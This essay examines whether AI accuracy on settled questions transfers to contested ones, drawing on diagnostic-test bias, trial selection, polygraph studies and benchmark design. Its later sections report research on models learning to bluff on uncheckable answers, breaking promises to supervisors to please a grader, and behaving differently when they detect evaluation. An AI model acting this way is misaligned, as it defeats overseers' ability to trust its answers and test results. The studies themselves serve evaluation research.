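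Among 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from the 1990s, those that compared sick patients with a separate group of controls reported, on average, a diagnostic odds ratio three times as high as those that tested ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). This ratio is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. Inflation of this size would make a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity appear to have about 87% of each. A later analysis of 487 studies estimated that comparing severe cases with healthy people inflated the ratio nearly fivefold, but only five studies had used that design, so the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

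The sample can also be skewed towards hard cases. In the same later analysis, studies that recruited patients because a doctor had referred them for the test reported odds ratios half as high as studies that recruited by symptoms. This may be because doctors don't refer people whose diagnosis is already obvious.

### Why disputes that reach trial are unusual

Courts can produce this second kind of skew. Most lawsuits "settle" in the legal sense, meaning that the parties reach a private compromise and nobody decides who was right. Only the remaining cases end in a verdict that could serve as an answer key. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that these cases are not a random sample of all disputes.

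Klerman and Lee (2025) set out the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Cases lie on a line from careful defendants to careless ones, and the defendant is liable past a certain point. Each side estimates where its case falls, with some error. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal boundary, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence, the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%, which is 34 percentage points lower. If both estimates then move two standard deviations towards the careful end, the two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but they now put the plaintiff's chance at 2.2% and 0.1%, only about 2 points apart.

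The model predicts a trial when no payment would suit both sides better than going to court, which happens when

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

The plaintiff and the defendant each estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate is higher than the defendant's by more than the extra combined cost of a trial over a compromise, as a share of the damages at stake. If that extra cost is 20% of the damages, a pair goes to court when the plaintiff's estimate is 34 points higher, but settles when it is 2 points higher. The estimates differ more in close cases, so close cases go to trial and clear ones mostly disappear from the record.

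This leads to Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs should win about 50% of trials wherever the law draws the line. If nearly all the cases that reach trial lie close to the boundary, about half should fall on each side of it. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that the prediction holds in the limit as the parties' errors shrink towards zero, provided both sides have the same amount at stake.

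Real litigation often doesn't meet these conditions. A doctor accused of malpractice may stand to lose their reputation as well as the damages, and the model then predicts that plaintiffs win less than half the time. Parties also predict outcomes less well than Priest and Klein supposed. The two noticed that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% ended in compromise, but judges dismiss or decide many cases before trial. Klerman and Lee put the rate of compromise at around two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere. Finally, one side may know more than the other. If doctors who know they made a mistake accept an offer and those who know they didn't choose to fight, the cases that reach trial are mostly ones where the defendant is in the right, rather than close calls.

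The evidence that trials are a skewed sample is much better than the evidence for the 50% figure. In a study that Klerman and Lee describe, Studdert and Mello had experts review malpractice claims, including those that never reached a court. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error. Plaintiffs won few trials. An AI that always ruled for the doctor would therefore match most verdicts, but it would do worse on the claims that ended in a payment, which more often involved a real error.

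Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, found that plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, and that win rates varied widely from half where trials were common, which fits the model. A study of contingency-fee cases in New York City does not fit it, because the average award at trial, adjusted for the chance of losing, was almost the same as the average private payment. So verdicts are skewed differently in different fields of law, and it can be hard to tell how from the verdicts alone.

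### When the test helps to write the answer key

A polygraph records signs of arousal, such as changes in breathing and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. To measure its accuracy on real suspects, researchers need to know who was guilty, and they often count suspects as guilty if they confessed. But examiners usually interrogate the people who fail the test, and those interrogations produce the confessions.

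Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph and 60 fail. Examiners press those 60 to confess, and 30 do. The 40 who passed go home, and the police later catch two of them by other means. A study of only confirmed cases would include 32 guilty people, 30 of whom failed, so the polygraph would appear to catch 94% of the guilty when it actually catches 60%. Such studies also miss errors about innocent people. An innocent suspect who fails almost never confesses, so unless the real culprit turns up, nobody discovers the error and the case never enters a study. Some agencies close the investigation after a failed test, which makes discovery even less likely.

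The Center for Inquiry (2005) calls the resulting bias substantial and adds that some confessions are false. Suspects may confess falsely in the hope of lighter treatment, and some trust the polygraph so much that they begin to doubt their own memory.

*Does Confession Criterion Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy* compared guilty suspects who confessed with guilty suspects who did not confess but were caught by other means, using cases from a large United States government programme. The polygraph did equally well on both groups, so the paper concludes that the broad claim that relying on confessions contaminates a study is overstated. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it can't rule out the bias, because a guilty person who passed the test and was never caught would be in neither group. The paper also notes that the problem remains possible in poorly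 controlled studies.

It is hard to say how much confessions inflate the published figures overall. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reports that in studies where about 10% of truthful people failed the test, it identified between 43% and 100% of guilty people. The committee attributes the spread to small samples, different testing conditions and uneven methods.

Medicine has better measurements of how a test can influence the answers it is checked against. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman list several ways this can happen, including incorporation bias, in which the test result is part of the diagnosis used to check it. In the 218 evaluations from the 1990s, the odds ratio was 2.2 times as high when doctors confirmed positive and negative results by different methods, and 1.3 times as high when whoever made the final diagnosis already knew the test result.

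A language model has usually learned from the same literature that the writers of the answer key relied on. If that literature contains a mistake, the model and the key will often share it, and the model gets credit for a wrong answer. Benchmark builders can make this worse by rechecking only the questions that leading models miss. Say a key of 1,000 answers has 50 errors, and a model repeats 20 of them and disagrees with the other 30. Rechecking the model's apparent mistakes will find the 30 and leave the 20. That inflates the score by only two percentage points, and this kind of bias is probably minor in textbook science, where keys contain few errors. It could be much larger on a contested question, where the prevailing view is more likely to be wrong.

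AI has also begun to settle questions itself, as when Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A proof checker can verify such answers, but a test made up only of problems that AI has solved would leave out the ones it can't solve.

### Questions that benchmark builders delete

Many contested questions never reach an answer key because somebody removes them. For example, medical researchers used to routinely leave out patients whose diagnosis was uncertain, because the standard way to calculate sensitivity and specificity requires every patient to be classified as having the disease or not.

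Benchmark builders face the same pressure. GPQA Diamond consists mainly of questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Its questions are hard because they require knowledge that few people have, but people who have it arrive at the same answer.

Someone building a dataset of posts labelled hateful or acceptable might ask five people about each post and keep it only if at least four agree. If 95% of the public would give a post the same label, it passes this filter about 98% of the time. If the public is evenly divided on a post, it passes 37.5% of the time. Suppose the public is evenly divided on 300 of 1,000 posts and 95% agree on each of the other 700. The filter keeps about 112 of the divided posts and 684 of the others, which reduces the share of divided posts from 30% to 14%. The divided posts that remain also have arbitrary labels, because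 another five people could easily have voted the other way.

Deleting disputed items makes a test better for ranking models on clear cases. Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them was careless or the question was badly worded, and scoring a model against essentially random labels isn't useful. But the score then mainly reflects posts that people already agree about, while a content moderator mostly wants help with the others. It also can't show whether the model recognises disputed posts, because a test that leaves out most of them doesn't penalise a model for confidently labelling every post.

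Users of a benchmark often can't find out what its builders removed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and reports that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a dataset was made. One study it cites found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains, so a filter chosen for one purpose may affect results for another.

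### Can the skew be measured?

Someone who trusts benchmark scores could accept all this and still reply that settled and contested questions lie on the same scale, with contested ones further along it. Some settled questions were never in doubt, while others divided experts for decades. If a tester ranks settled questions by how contested they used to be, the change in an AI's accuracy along that ranking should indicate how well it will judge questions that are still contested.

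In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), clinicians examined 366 patients and estimated how likely each was to have a urinary infection before anyone ran a test. Technicians who didn't know these estimates then ran a dipstick test and a laboratory culture, which was used to determine who was infected. Among the 107 patients judged more likely than not to have an infection, the dipstick caught 92% of infections. Among the other 259, it caught 56%, though this figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3% to 79%.

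A tester could grade settled questions in a similar way, by how many years they were in dispute or by the share of experts who still dissented shortly before they were settled. Suppose an AI correctly answers 98% of the questions that nobody disputed, 86% of those on which 20% of experts had dissented, and 74% of those on which 40% had. Its accuracy falls by 0.6 points for each extra point of dissent, so if the trend continued, it would score 68% where experts were evenly split. Another AI's accuracy might fall only half as fast, which would make it the better choice for contested questions even if both had the same average benchmark score.

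A steep slope is strong evidence that the headline score overstates how well the AI can do on disputed questions. The AI has probably read how these old disputes ended, so if it still does worse on them, it is unlikely to do better on disputes that are still open. A flat slope is harder to interpret, because the AI might judge difficult evidence well or might just remember the outcomes. Testers can try to separate these explanations by using questions that were settled only after the model's training ended.

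Extending the line also assumes that the same pattern holds beyond the data. The dipstick researchers didn't need this assumption, because the culture gave an answer for every patient, including the most doubtful ones. Past disputes have answers only if they ended, and they often ended because decisive evidence turned up. Two questions may each have divided experts 60 to 40, with one since resolved by a new measurement and the other still open. They have the same grade, but the open question may lack the kind of evidence that resolved the other.

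The grade may also measure the wrong thing. Usher-Smith and colleagues mention an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result raised the odds of disease 17-fold in patients with lower blood pressure but only 3.8-fold in those with higher blood pressure. Sorting patients by how doubtful their diagnosis was would not have revealed that difference. Likewise, a dispute can last for decades because the evidence is balanced, because someone with money or a reputation at stake keeps it going, or because a government withholds records. An AI might do well on the second kind of dispute, where the evidence could be clear to a disinterested reader, and badly on the other two.

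It is better to obtain answers for cases that normally have none, as Klerman did with private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century. Early in the century, judges let the parties end a prosecution by private agreement, but later they took a jury's verdict anyway. For a while the parties kept making agreements, apparently not expecting the judges to ignore them, so there are verdicts for both the cases they fought and the cases they settled privately. Juries convicted 82% of defendants in the first group and 37% in the second.

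Researchers could try something similar by paying experts to investigate a random sample of unresolved factual claims. Many claims are unresolved only because nobody has looked closely, and the experts would settle a good number of these. If an AI answered before the experts reported, its accuracy on the claims they settled would be a better guide to its judgement on contested questions than its score on questions that someone had already chosen to settle. But the experts would make little progress on the origin of COVID-19, which many capable people have already investigated and for which the missing records are in China.

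## Why do AI models get settled questions right, and do the same causes work on contested ones?

Even if a tester found settled questions exactly as hard as the contested ones, a model might answer the settled ones correctly for a reason that doesn't apply to the others. There are at least five possible reasons. The model may recall what most writers say, weigh the evidence, use a skill it picked up from tasks with quick feedback, or give the kind of answer it learned that graders like. It may also be right partly because nobody with an interest in the answer has distorted its sources or its training. Models probably combine all five, in proportions that vary by question.

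### Recalling what most writers say

A language model learns by predicting text, so it tends to give the most common answer in its training data. That answer is nearly always right for a settled question, but for a contested one it is the majority view if there is one, or else the view of whichever side wrote more.

Harry Collins, the sociologist who doubted that physicists could check a gravitational-wave detector independently of its results, thinks recall explains most of what models get right. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that new science takes shape mostly in conversation among small groups of specialists, and that models have access only to what those groups later write down. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One called it professionally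 done, but they all chose to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a type of attack on relativity that physicists had stopped taking seriously. Little of this knowledge is in print. A model could approximate this knowledge by counting citations, but Collins and Thorne point out that this would also rule out every radical new idea, because at first hardly anyone has written about it.

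Collins and Thorne also tested models on altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host then opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne suspect that Fraser's puzzle had entered the training text or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. So in April 2025 they gave 20 models a new version in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching to win the car. The ten people whose replies they counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

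This shows that the models followed a familiar pattern, but it is weak evidence that they could do nothing else. The puzzle never says what the contestant wants, so it is reasonable to assume they want the car. The researchers had also just explained the original puzzle to the human respondents, which may have alerted them that something had changed. In another variant, the doors were opaque but the goats left droppings on their way in. ChatGPT solved it, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

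Their wider claim is that models fail as soon as a question has no discussion in the written record. That doesn't fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities, that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. They could reply that mathematics resembles what they call hypernormal science, in which everyone agrees on the procedures and progress consists of solving set puzzles, and that they expect machines to contribute there. But that reply would concede that models do more than recall. Their argument would then hold mainly for contested questions, which are the least like set puzzles.

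The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about recall in Overcoming Bias' *LLM-judged policy debates*. He thinks that models give the conventional wisdom when simply asked about policy, but that they have also learned many expert findings that conflict with it, and their answers don't reflect the conflict until somebody points it out. He therefore proposes debates with a model as judge. Two debaters and the model each write down an initial position on a policy claim. The debaters then submit analyses that cite expert sources, and the model responds and revises its position. After three rounds the model gives a verdict, which should depend less on conventional wisdom and more on what the experts' findings imply.

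One reader objected that models are so easy to manipulate that the debate would become a contest of "magic phrases". Another disputed Hanson's belief that people are less likely to accuse a model of political bias, saying that all sides already do. This reader added that nobody can refute the accusation because nobody can trace the model's reasoning, and that bias enters through both the training text and the manufacturer's filters.

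Testers can check for manipulation by running the same debates on settled questions, with one debater assigned to the wrong side. If the model moves as far towards false claims as towards true ones, it is responding to the debaters' skill. If its verdicts are right more often than its initial positions, the arguments have helped. But the true side of a settled question usually has much better arguments, so a model might pass this test and still be easy to mislead where the arguments are more even.

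The best way to separate recall from judgement is to test models on claims that experts later rejected. For example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was often responsible. A model that had read only earlier medical writing, and was then given Marshall and Warren's evidence, could get the answer right only by going against nearly everything it had read. Current models have already read about the discovery, so they can't be tested this way. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests training models with strict historical cutoffs to test forecasting methods. Those models could also be used for this test.

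### Weighing the evidence

A model can also reach the right answer by assessing the evidence. People who trust AI on contested factual questions usually hope that this is the main reason models get settled questions right, because it should work on contested ones too. But a model can be good enough at weighing evidence to answer settled questions without being good enough to answer contested ones.

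Suppose that a model counts the same evidence more than once. Ten independent studies each favour answer A by 3 to 1, and one study favours answer B by 4 to 1, but the model treats five articles about the study favouring B as five separate studies. The correct odds are 3¹⁰/4, or about 15,000 to 1 for A. The model arrives at 3¹⁰/4⁵, or about 58 to 1 for A, so it still gets the right answer. Now suppose that only two studies favour A. The correct odds are 9/4, a little over 2 to 1 for A, but the model arrives at 9/1,024, or about 114 to 1 for B. The same mistake produces a wrong answer only in the second case, so a test on settled questions would not reveal it.

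Testers don't need an answer key to check whether a model counts the same evidence twice. They can give it one report in several wordings and see whether its confidence rises. Removing a key piece of evidence, as in comparative process tracing, wouldn't reveal this fault. That test separates a model that uses evidence from one that recites an answer, and a model that counts evidence twice would pass it.

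Some direct evidence suggests that models are worse at assessing evidence than at technical work. *K-Bench* (2026) grades models on real scientific requests to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The top five models used a command line in at least three-quarters of their runs and wrote readable answers, but they still lost points on the science. Better models differed from worse ones in whether they checked sources, whether their claims matched the files they had produced, and whether they disclosed any mismatch.

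### Skill from quick feedback

Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This works best when a program can do the scoring, for instance by running the model's code. Forethought gives this as one reason AI agents are so good at coding.

Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) compares building technology with understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Building technology usually has better feedback, is easier to describe with precise mathematical models, and is less political. It also divides more neatly into specialised parts, while understanding the world requires people to combine messy information from many fields. Finnveden says all four differences have exceptions but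 hold often enough to affect which methods work best.

The origin of COVID-19 is difficult in all four ways. There is no result to correct a wrong answer, and Weissman's calculation depends on a probability without a good historical record to support it. An answer has to combine virology with the geography of Wuhan and the habits of its laboratories, and two governments care about the conclusion. Skill that a model learned by writing code might still help with parts of the problem, such as checking the arithmetic.

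Forecasting is an intermediate case, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting tools without serious difficulty in deciding what counts as correct, but is much more worried about conceptual research. People are bad at telling whether an explanation clarifies something or merely feels satisfying, so training on their approval could produce writing that is persuasive rather than true.

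If quick feedback is the main cause of accuracy, models should do best on coding, worse on forecasting, and worse still on strategy and philosophy, even on questions people find equally hard. The decline should be smaller for a model with a general ability to weigh evidence. Researchers can measure performance on coding and forecasting fairly well, but they lack an answer key for strategy and philosophy.

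Feedback can also teach the wrong habit when it can confirm only one of the possible answers. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model has to say whether a piece of code is correct. If it says the code has a bug, it gives an input on which the code fails, and a test can confirm this. No test can confirm that the code is correct, so the scoring program rewards that answer whenever its tests find no bug, which means the model can earn rewards by bluffing.

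Whether the model learns to bluff depends on which answer earns more points. Suppose the tests miss half of the bugs, so that calling buggy code correct earns 0.5 points on average, and a confirmed bug earns 1 point. If the model can find a failing input for 40% of buggy programs, looking for one earns 0.4 points on average, and training pushes it towards bluffing. If it can find one for 60% of them, looking earns 0.6 points, and training favours honesty. The paper calls this a race because the model's success rate rises during training and has to rise before the model learns to bluff. No test can confirm or refute an answer to a contested question, so a model that has learned to bluff where nobody can check has no incentive to stop.

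### Pleasing a grader

A model that has learned to predict what its grader wants will give right answers as long as the grader rewards right answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training.

For each version, they trained two copies on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set said that the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had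 learned that it rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains why the experiment needed two copies and two authorities. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code and then started using it, the model might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like the style, or the documents might have brought the style to mind. Setting the grader against another authority helps to separate these explanations. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to favour one authority, and on one coding test it identified the right authority each time.

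These results show that honest behaviour can depend on what a model believes about its grader. They don't show how often released models behave this way, because the tested models had not received safety training. Nothing ties such a model's behaviour to its developers' intentions when there is no grader, and it produces whatever looks correct when the grader is flawed. A grader marking an essay on the origin of COVID-19 can reward balance, caution or agreement with an official report, but not correctness, because the answer is still disputed.

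This method could be used on contested questions because it doesn't need an answer key. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that graders favour a laboratory origin, and another to believe that they favour a natural one. If the model weighs the evidence, both copies should give similar odds. If the odds differ greatly, beliefs about the grader are affecting the answer.

### When nobody has a stake in the answer

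Nobody gains much from a wrong answer to a chemistry exam question. Textbook writers, the model's developers and its users all have little reason to mislead. This helps accuracy mainly by removing a source of error, and that source is often present on contested questions.

The distortion can start with the sources. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them said no, in line with large studies. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had just announced a major research effort into the causes of autism, with vaccines among the factors to explore. Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking the question to see whether the resulting publications or political pressure on developers change the answers. If the answers change without better evidence, that would show how easily a slanted literature or a developer's intervention can move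 a model.

Developers may also have their own leanings. Forethought warns that someone with an agenda could build a tool that claims to be neutral, and that commercial incentives could lead a tool to praise itself and disparage its rivals. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings will also teach a model to flatter them.

Finnveden suggests several tests that could help find these distortions. Evaluators can look for contradictions between what a model tells different audiences, or compare its answers to questions that differ only in whether they touch on a politically sensitive topic or the developer's commercial interests. For instance, they could ask about the origin of COVID-19 once as a user convinced of a laboratory leak and once as a user convinced of a natural origin. A model that flatters users would give them different odds. The users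 should state only their opinions, because a model would be right to adjust its answer if one of them offered new evidence.

A model that learned from slanted literature would pass this test, because it would give everyone the same slanted answer. Testers could detect the slant by giving the model evidence that both sides accept as fair and comparing its answer with the one it gives from memory.

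### Models that notice when they are being tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. The results were accurate for the laboratory, but regulators could learn almost nothing from them about the same car's emissions on the road. The same problem would arise if a model could detect which questions people can check and behaved differently on the rest.

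If a model tries to be right only when someone can check its answers, even a perfect score on every type of settled question would be compatible with any level of accuracy on contested ones. Dividing the questions into narrower types doesn't help, and neither does testing the model on old disputes that experts have since resolved, because someone can check the answer to any question that has an answer key. A spectrometer doesn't have this problem, because it can't detect whether it is being calibrated.

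Researchers have mostly studied a related ability, telling a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal signals of six models and found that, in all six, a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes some of the clues that a prompt is a test, such as multiple-choice options, stiff and formal wording, and questions the model remembers from well-known benchmarks. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

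OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this as a problem of external validity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers compared six models' behaviour on a safety test, which measured whether they respect warnings, with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

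Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. But newer models may differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. The sentence lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate from 57% to 53% and Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

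The effect can also go the other way. In OpenAI's study, the models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Their beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately.

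Most of this evidence is about conduct, such as cheating and obeying rules, and little of it is about whether models answer factual questions less accurately when nobody is scoring them. It therefore doesn't show that current models put less effort into contested questions. But models could easily recognise a contested question. A model may have to look for subtle clues to tell a simulated coding task from a real one, whereas anyone who has read about the origin of COVID-19 knows that no answer key exists. Reinforcement learning on exam-like questions could create a gap in effort without any scheming, by making a model careful with questions that look like an exam and leaving its habits elsewhere unchanged.

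### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

The best evidence that accuracy carries over comes from a method that explains a model's success by what each question requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, and checked that its ratings agreed with people's. Most scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, and they cover abilities such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. One scale rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The researchers also rated how hard each answer is to guess.

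They then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's ability is 2 on a scale where a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and that gap explains why. To make more exact predictions, the researchers trained a simple program for each model that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of success.

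They measured these predictions with a statistic called AUROC. If one question is picked at random from those the model got right and another from those it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
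| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of 15 models, weighted by accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The predicted probabilities were also close to actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A rival program that read the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. A benchmark's average score would get 0.5 because it can't predict which individual questions a model will get right. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That number appears to be the AUROC for familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions and is higher than the figures for new material.

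These results support the transfer assumption. They show that the demands that make questions hard for a model on one benchmark also make questions hard for it on unseen benchmarks, and that people can identify these demands without knowing how the model will answer. Someone could rate a contested question on the same scales and see whether it requires more than the model has shown it can do.

But the predictions got worse as the questions became less familiar, most quickly for reasoning models such as o1. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions and to their benchmarks not covering some combinations of demands. They expect more varied data to improve the predictions. Contested questions are likely to involve combinations that the benchmarks miss.

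A more basic limit is that every question in the study has a known answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the demands as what "a fully competent solver" needs to produce a correct answer. For the origin of COVID-19, a solver could have every ability on the list and still lack the records from Wuhan. The scales also measure only what a model can do, so they would miss a tendency to flatter users or try to please graders. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also sets out to measure such tendencies.

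### Accuracy and admitting ignorance

On contested questions, how much a model knows often matters less than whether it recognises how little anyone knows. Accuracy scores usually don't measure this, because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. Artificial Analysis separates the two in its AA-Omniscience test, which records how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the maximum effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

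Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, so their accuracy scores are equal. The first guesses wrongly on 59% of the remaining questions and leaves the others unanswered. That makes about 24 wrong answers, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. The second guesses wrongly on only 4% of the remaining questions, or about 2, so 97% of its answers are right.

*K-Bench* found a similar split in scientific work. Models overclaimed in 6.4% to 68.2% of their assessments, and the rate didn't track overall quality. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.16 points higher overall than one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but it overclaimed in 32.6% of its assessments, compared with 9.7% for the OpenAI model.

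A model that admits it doesn't know an obscure fact may still be overconfident about a dispute it has read thousands of pages about. AA-Omniscience can't detect this because its questions have known answers. A closer test would use questions that nobody can yet answer. For example, no one has identified the first person to catch COVID-19, so a model that confidently names someone is either guessing or repeating someone else's guess.

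## What happens when AI is trained on easy questions and tested on harder or political ones?

Nobody can train a model on the correct answers to contested questions, because people disagree about which answers are correct. Developers can instead train it on settled questions and hope the improvement carries over to contested ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization, and they test it by controlling what a model is trained on and measuring its performance on harder or more divisive material. They need known answers to score the model, so they mostly use stand-ins for contested questions, such as college exams or political statements that fact-checkers have rated.

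*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why developers may have to train AI on easier tasks than the ones they want it to do. On "fuzzy" research tasks, a reviewer's approval doesn't show that the work is correct, so training a model on approval isn't enough. If developers train it on easier tasks instead, they have to predict how it will behave on the fuzzy ones, because they can't score it there.

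### Early results

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college physics. They sorted the questions by difficulty, using measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They then gave Llama-2-70b, an open model, either easy examples, hard examples or none, and tested it on hard questions. Their main measure was the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples also provided:

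(score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

For instance, if a model scores 50% on hard questions with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points gained with hard examples, or 80%. In the experiments, the share recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the gap in difficulty was very wide. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

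This measure compares two ways of training, so it is a poor guide to accuracy. The model in the invented example recovered 80% of the benefit and still got 42% of the hard questions wrong. In the real experiments, accuracy fell as questions got harder, by every measure of difficulty. The results are therefore better evidence for training on easy questions than for trusting a model on hard questions because it does well on easy ones.

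Hase and colleagues found that as few as ten easy examples were enough, and they suspect that the examples draw out what the model has already learned. That explanation makes sense for college physics, which many textbooks in the model's training data cover. But the researchers warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, and that the model may have memorised some of the test questions.

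Easy examples also have a practical advantage, because experts make more mistakes when they label hard questions. In one test on college questions, training on easy examples with 10% wrong labels worked better than training on hard examples with 20% wrong labels. Labels for contested questions could be wrong much more often than that, so developers have good reason to train on settled questions even if this only partly improves a model's judgement on contested ones.

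In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the related problem of how people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and the strong model's score with correct labels this training recovered. For example, if those scores are 60% and 90%, a strong model that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions.

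The strong model learned much less from its weak teacher when it had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. This was the task closest to a matter of judgement; the others were chess puzzles and standard language benchmarks. Rewarding confidence is also a questionable remedy for contested questions, where a good answer is often uncertain.

Hase and colleagues point out another problem with this way of scoring. A strong model can be much better than its weak teacher even before it trains on the teacher's labels. If the strong model in the example already scored 75% without training, it would appear to have recovered half of the gap even though the weak labels had contributed nothing.

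Burns and colleagues note two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The strong model had read a great deal of human writing at or above the level of the test, so the right answers were easy to elicit. It also may not have learned to imitate the small model's mistakes, whereas future models will know human mistakes well. The second difference matters for politics, because a model has read millions of examples of the mistakes people on each side make.

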